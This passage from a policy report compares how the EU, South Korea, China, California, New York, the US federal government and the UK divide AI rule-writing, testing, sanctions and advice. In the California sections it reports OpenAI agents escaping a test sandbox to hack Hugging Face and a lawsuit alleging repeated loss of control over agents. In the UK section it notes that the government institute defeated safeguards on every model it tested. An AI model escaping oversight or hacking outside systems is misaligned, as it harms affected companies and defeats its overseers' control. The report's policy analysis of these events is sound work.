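The panel's mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do, so it asked regulators for nothing specific. Bengio also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, which gave the brief's ideas a direct route to Brussels. Less than three weeks later, the Scientific Panel discussed escapes and the difficulty of monitoring new models, though this does not prove that the brief caused the discussion. Because the two panels share a prominent member, they do not provide two fully independent opinions.

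#### The Commission's ethics and science advisers

On 16 November two groups that advise the Commission on policy, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Neither group tests models, so the statement's authority comes from the groups' expertise rather than from new evidence.

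They want the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively and avoid weakening existing law. Low-risk uses may advance faster, but systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing and human oversight. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. Finally, they want Europe to learn from near misses as well as failures, which goes further than the code of practice's rules on reporting incidents.

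The Commission does not have to follow this advice. Eleven days later, it issued a call for proposals on embedded evaluations. The call fits the recommendation on independent testing, but it cites the evaluators' own proposals, not the statement.

#### The letter to heads of government

The open letter by The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain is political advocacy based on public events. The organisations cite the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos and incidents in which AI systems attacked European computer networks, according to Uuk. They want full enforcement, the means to check companies' declarations, and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them.

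The heads of government cannot order the AI Office to fine a company, but they can influence the office's budget and decide whether to back the Canadian proposal. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic are possible and would match the letter's demand for stronger steps. But the Commission had questioned both companies before the letter, so there is little reason to credit the letter with any proceedings.

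### Access, money and secrecy

Access can put pressure on an evaluator, as METR's position illustrates. In August METR published embarrassing findings about OpenAI, and in November OpenAI made it one of its four assessors. This suggests that an evaluator can criticise a laboratory and still be invited back. But METR could now lose a continuing arrangement, and outsiders cannot tell whether that will affect how it words its next report.

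In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed independence rules cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage, which is one of his main objections to them. The rules also overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could follow them while negotiating for a well-paid job at the laboratory she was assessing. They also allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

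In an earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced personal and financial ties among the Forum's twelve members. He found that many members had links to the AI industry or to charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on extreme risks from AI. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

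These ties do not show that anyone softened a finding, and METR's report on OpenAI is evidence that evaluators with such ties can be critical. People who understand how laboratories train their models have often worked in or with one, so a strict ban on former employees would exclude much of the available expertise. Disclosure and waiting periods would deal with the most serious conflicts while excluding fewer experts. Shared funders can also narrow what evaluators study. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. GovAI's three starting points, for instance, all concern a company's internal use of AI, and none would reveal whether a released model disadvantages women.

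Martino Lena points out that laboratories still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Even an evaluator with an employee's access could confirm that a company followed its plan without asking whether the plan was good enough. She proposes a public classification of these choices. Companies would still be free to make them, but the AI Office could compare them across companies. The Office needs such comparisons because each signatory of the code sets its own limit for acceptable risk.

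Confidentiality makes it harder to check the evaluators. A laboratory has good reason to remove instructions for a cyberattack from a report, but it could also remove a result that makes its safeguards look weak. If the report marks where material was removed and the evaluator is allowed to say whether the removal affects the conclusions, readers can at least judge how far to trust the rest. The Office plans to discuss this at the January workshop and could include the right to make such statements in its criteria for independence.

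The most thorough remedy for dependence on one client would be to stop laboratories from choosing and paying their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If companies paid into a common fund and this body assigned the work, our firm of biologists could publish a damaging report without risking 70% of its income. The clearinghouse would itself need protection from the companies that financed it, and it could not make up for a shortage of experts. Laboratories would also have to admit the evaluators it chose. In the EU, only the Commission can require that, by appointing the evaluators itself under Article 92.

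## How South Korea, China, the United States and the United Kingdom divide the same tasks

Other governments must also decide who writes the technical detail of AI rules, who tests the most capable models, who can punish companies and who advises. South Korea gives most of this work to a ministry, and China to its internet regulator. In the United States, a few states have laws on the most capable models, while federal agencies rely on voluntary testing and, since June 2026, on export controls. The United Kingdom has a public testing institute but no law requiring companies to let it test their models.

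### South Korea: one ministry and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Like the EU's act, the Korean act covers foreign companies and has separate duties for sensitive uses, generative AI and very large models. It contains only high-level requirements, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The Ministry of Science and ICT supplies the technical detail through the decree, which binds companies, and through non-binding guidelines.

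This is a fast way to make rules. South Korea's parliament passed the act in December 2024, and both the act and the decree were in force 13 months later. But the ministry announced the final decree only on 24 December 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), leaving companies four weeks to adapt. The ministry changed little after the public consultation, so companies could rely on the draft, but anyone who had hoped to improve it had little influence.

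South Korea's extra safety duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations across all stages of training, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, though AlgeriaTech wrongly treats the two as the same. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's.

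South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute, evaluates advanced models but cannot punish their developers. The ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose fines of up to KRW 30 million (Park 2026), or less than EUR 20,000. A model provider with turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined more than 30,000 times as much in the EU. Such a company would care much more about an order to correct or suspend its service than about the Korean fine.

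For now the ministry uses neither. Its grace period of at least a year covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, so enforcement will begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry refused to suspend the duties, Yoo reports, so companies must still comply with them. The privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The delay gives small firms time to learn the rules, with a help desk to answer their questions, but the ministry loses a year in which it could have learned from investigations where the rules fail.

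The National AI Strategy Committee, formerly the National AI Committee, advises the government. IAPP sees the new name as a move from oversight towards economic growth. Like the EU's AI Office, the ministry has a conflict of interest because it promotes the industry it supervises.

### China: a mandatory standard in under a year

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, including what chatbots and image generators produce. Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, where engineers from large technology companies work with officials and researchers under the CAC's guidance. European harmonised standards are voluntary, but China can make a standard mandatory. It did so for the labelling of AI-generated content:

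1. In August 2023 TC260 published a voluntary guide to labelling.
2. In September 2024 the CAC released draft rules for public comment, along with a draft of the mandatory standard.
3. The standards authorities issued the final standard, GB 45438-2025, in February 2025. The CAC and three other government bodies issued the rules in March.
4. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

China's labelling standard took effect within a year of its public draft, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request to legal effect. The comparison slightly favours China, because a label is easier to specify than a quality management system or a test for bias.

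GB 45438-2025 requires the lettering of a label on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the letters "AI" in Morse code. Providers must also write their name or code into the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see, and online platforms must check the metadata and warn their users. The labelling rules are precise enough for an engineer to measure whether a label complies, but a company cannot substitute a better method, although a European standard would allow this.

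Enforcement followed within months. In November 2025 the CAC announced that it had acted against apps that failed to label their output, in some cases by removing them from app stores. In February 2026 it reported penalties against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of more than 540,000 items. These are the regulator's own figures, and they measure its enforcement activity, not how much unlabelled content remains. Anyone can still remove the metadata by taking a screenshot.

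In China, a company must assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the CAC before launching it to the public. The CAC can therefore prevent a product's release, which the AI Office cannot do with a general-purpose model. Under TC260's requirements, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The questions mainly concern forbidden content, including political content, so a chatbot could pass without anyone checking whether it can break into a computer network.

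China's system is weak on independence. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party. It guides TC260, the committee that writes the standards, and it also registers products and punishes companies. Experts advise through TC260 and state-backed research institutes, but unlike the EU's Scientific Panel, they have no formal right to warn the regulator about a model.

China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover the testing of unreleased models, where the EU's powers are in dispute.

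### California: companies write the rules they must follow

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves the technical detail to the companies. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above USD 500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, when they use outside testers and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than USD 1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

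A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to USD 1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and a court decides. This approach draws on the companies' expertise and adapts quickly, since a developer can revise its framework whenever testing methods improve. But it also encourages companies to make vague commitments, which are harder to break.

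*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's law as a way to gather evidence before governments adopt stricter rules. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the government learns of serious incidents.

#### The incident that nobody had to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California therefore has a clear right to some information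 about unreleased models, whereas the EU's right to it depends on a disputed reading of the AI Act.

However, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model to escape its developer's supervision counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

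KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and provoking a model to hack is different from provoking it to deceive its developer. But the state also decided that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

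In July the author of SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. By September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

#### Sanctions under older laws

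The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaching California's SB 53. The first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September the group said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In this second case an outsider compared a company's published promise with its conduct, which is how the law is meant to work.

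California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on much older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

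Bonta sued four months after the break-in, while the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers. General laws let Bonta sue quickly, and they apply whether or not OpenAI had released the model. But they offer much less certainty, because no statute specified in advance how secure a test environment had to be, and a judge will have to decide that afterwards.

#### Auditors and advice

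On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors. The first sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The second requires a state registry by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits after that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. The registry will have more legal force than the AI Office's proposed scores for evaluators, but it will come late for an industry that replaces its models several times a year.

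California has no equivalent of the EU's Scientific Panel. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with input from academics, companies and others. The state competes with AI laboratories for the same few specialists. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined its Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

### New York: an office that can write rules

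New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of the duties in California's law but adds a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has broad power to adopt rules as needed, which the agency in charge in California lacks.

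Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach USD 1 million for a first violation and USD 3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state, and pay a share of the office's running costs. These fees give the office a steadier income than the AI Office, which depends on the EU's ordinary budget.

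The department has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, which should help it judge how a laboratory contains its agents. But New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have had to be reported within New York's 72-hour deadline either. The department cannot change that definition through its own rules because it is set in the statute.

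The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. All three laws are under threat because President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. DWT regards the California and New York laws as prime targets. Companies that spend money complying with these laws cannot be sure that they will remain in force.

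### Washington: voluntary tests and export controls

At the federal level, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and other leading laboratories joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Voluntary testing needs no new law and can start as soon as a company shares a model. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements did not cover every leading company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

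On 2 June 2026 Trump gave much of the responsibility to the intelligence and security agencies through *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret benchmarks of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

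The NSA knows more about real cyberattacks than any AI regulator. But its benchmarks cover only cyberattacks, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The Commerce Department's standards agency, which houses CAISI and its expertise, is only consulted. The order creates no outside panel of advisers, and nobody outside the government can check a classified threshold.

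#### Ten days later

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the measure unprecedented (2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

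Two weeks later, the government partly lifted the ban but still controlled which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It lifted the rest on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

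In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises Trump. He says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models is unlikely to refuse a "voluntary" request. OpenAI's delayed launch supports this, but it is weaker evidence that every developer now needs permission, since the published cases concern two companies.

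The legal basis is uncertain. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a statute behind it, and the June order invokes no statute. Export law gives the Commerce Department real powers, but Congress wrote it to control what leaves the country, and this ban stopped Americans from using an American product. The ban ended in an agreement on safeguards, which left the legal question unresolved.

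No other government described here acted against a model so quickly. The EU could also order a provider to withdraw a model, but it would have to justify the decision and defend it in court. The US administration reportedly completed its framework for access to new models in early August and kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticised the secrecy that month, and the text was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October. A developer outside the talks therefore cannot know what the government expects, and officials could treat two companies differently without having to explain why.

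The export controls could also interfere with European supervision. If the AI Office demanded access to a model covered by a similar ban, the provider might have to break either US or EU law, because most of the Office's evaluators would be foreign nationals.

### The United Kingdom: testing without a regulator's powers

The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's technology department. It tests leading models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. In December 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. It has no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company.

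This has made it easier for the institute to concentrate on science. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A regulator with a case to prove might not have been able to publish such a comparison, and companies might have been less willing to help with it.

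The weakness of this arrangement is that companies can refuse to give the institute access. In *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024), Politico reported that several laboratories had not given the institute the early access they had promised months before. Cooperation has improved since then, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill and perhaps on the US government. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose the access its work depends on and would have no legal means of regaining it.

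In the United Kingdom, existing regulators impose sanctions and write guidance for their own fields. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The Act protects people who use online services, so it would not help Ofcom deal with an AI agent in one company's laboratory that broke into another company's systems.

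The UK government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but its AI Security Institute still lacks a regulator's statutory powers. The institute advises ministers directly and can warn them about a model before the public learns of the danger. It is less independent of the government than of the companies, because it belongs to a department that also promotes AI investment.

### The designs side by side

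| | Who writes the technical detail | Who tests the most capable models | Who can sanction | Who advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Private standards bodies for high-risk systems; independent chairs drafted the code of practice for models | Providers and evaluators they hire; the AI Office can demand access | The Commission for models; national authorities for most systems | Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum |
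| South Korea | Science ministry, by decree and guideline | Developers and the AI Safety Institute | Science ministry; fines up to KRW 30 million, suspended until at least January 2027 | National AI Strategy Committee |
| China | CAC and TC260 | Providers, before registration with the CAC | CAC and other government bodies | TC260's experts and state-backed institutes |
| California | Each large developer, in its own framework | Developers and outside testers they choose | Attorney general, through the courts; up to USD 1 million per violation of SB 53 | Department of Technology |
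| New York, from January 2027 | Each large developer; the Department of Financial Services can add rules | Developers and outside testers they choose | State authorities; up to USD 3 million for repeat violations | The new office, in annual reports |
| US federal government | NSA, in classified benchmarks | CAISI and security agencies, if developers agree | Commerce Department, through export controls | Other agencies; no outside panel under the June order |
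| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, in guidance for their own fields | AI Security Institute, if developers agree | Existing regulators, under general laws | AI Security Institute |
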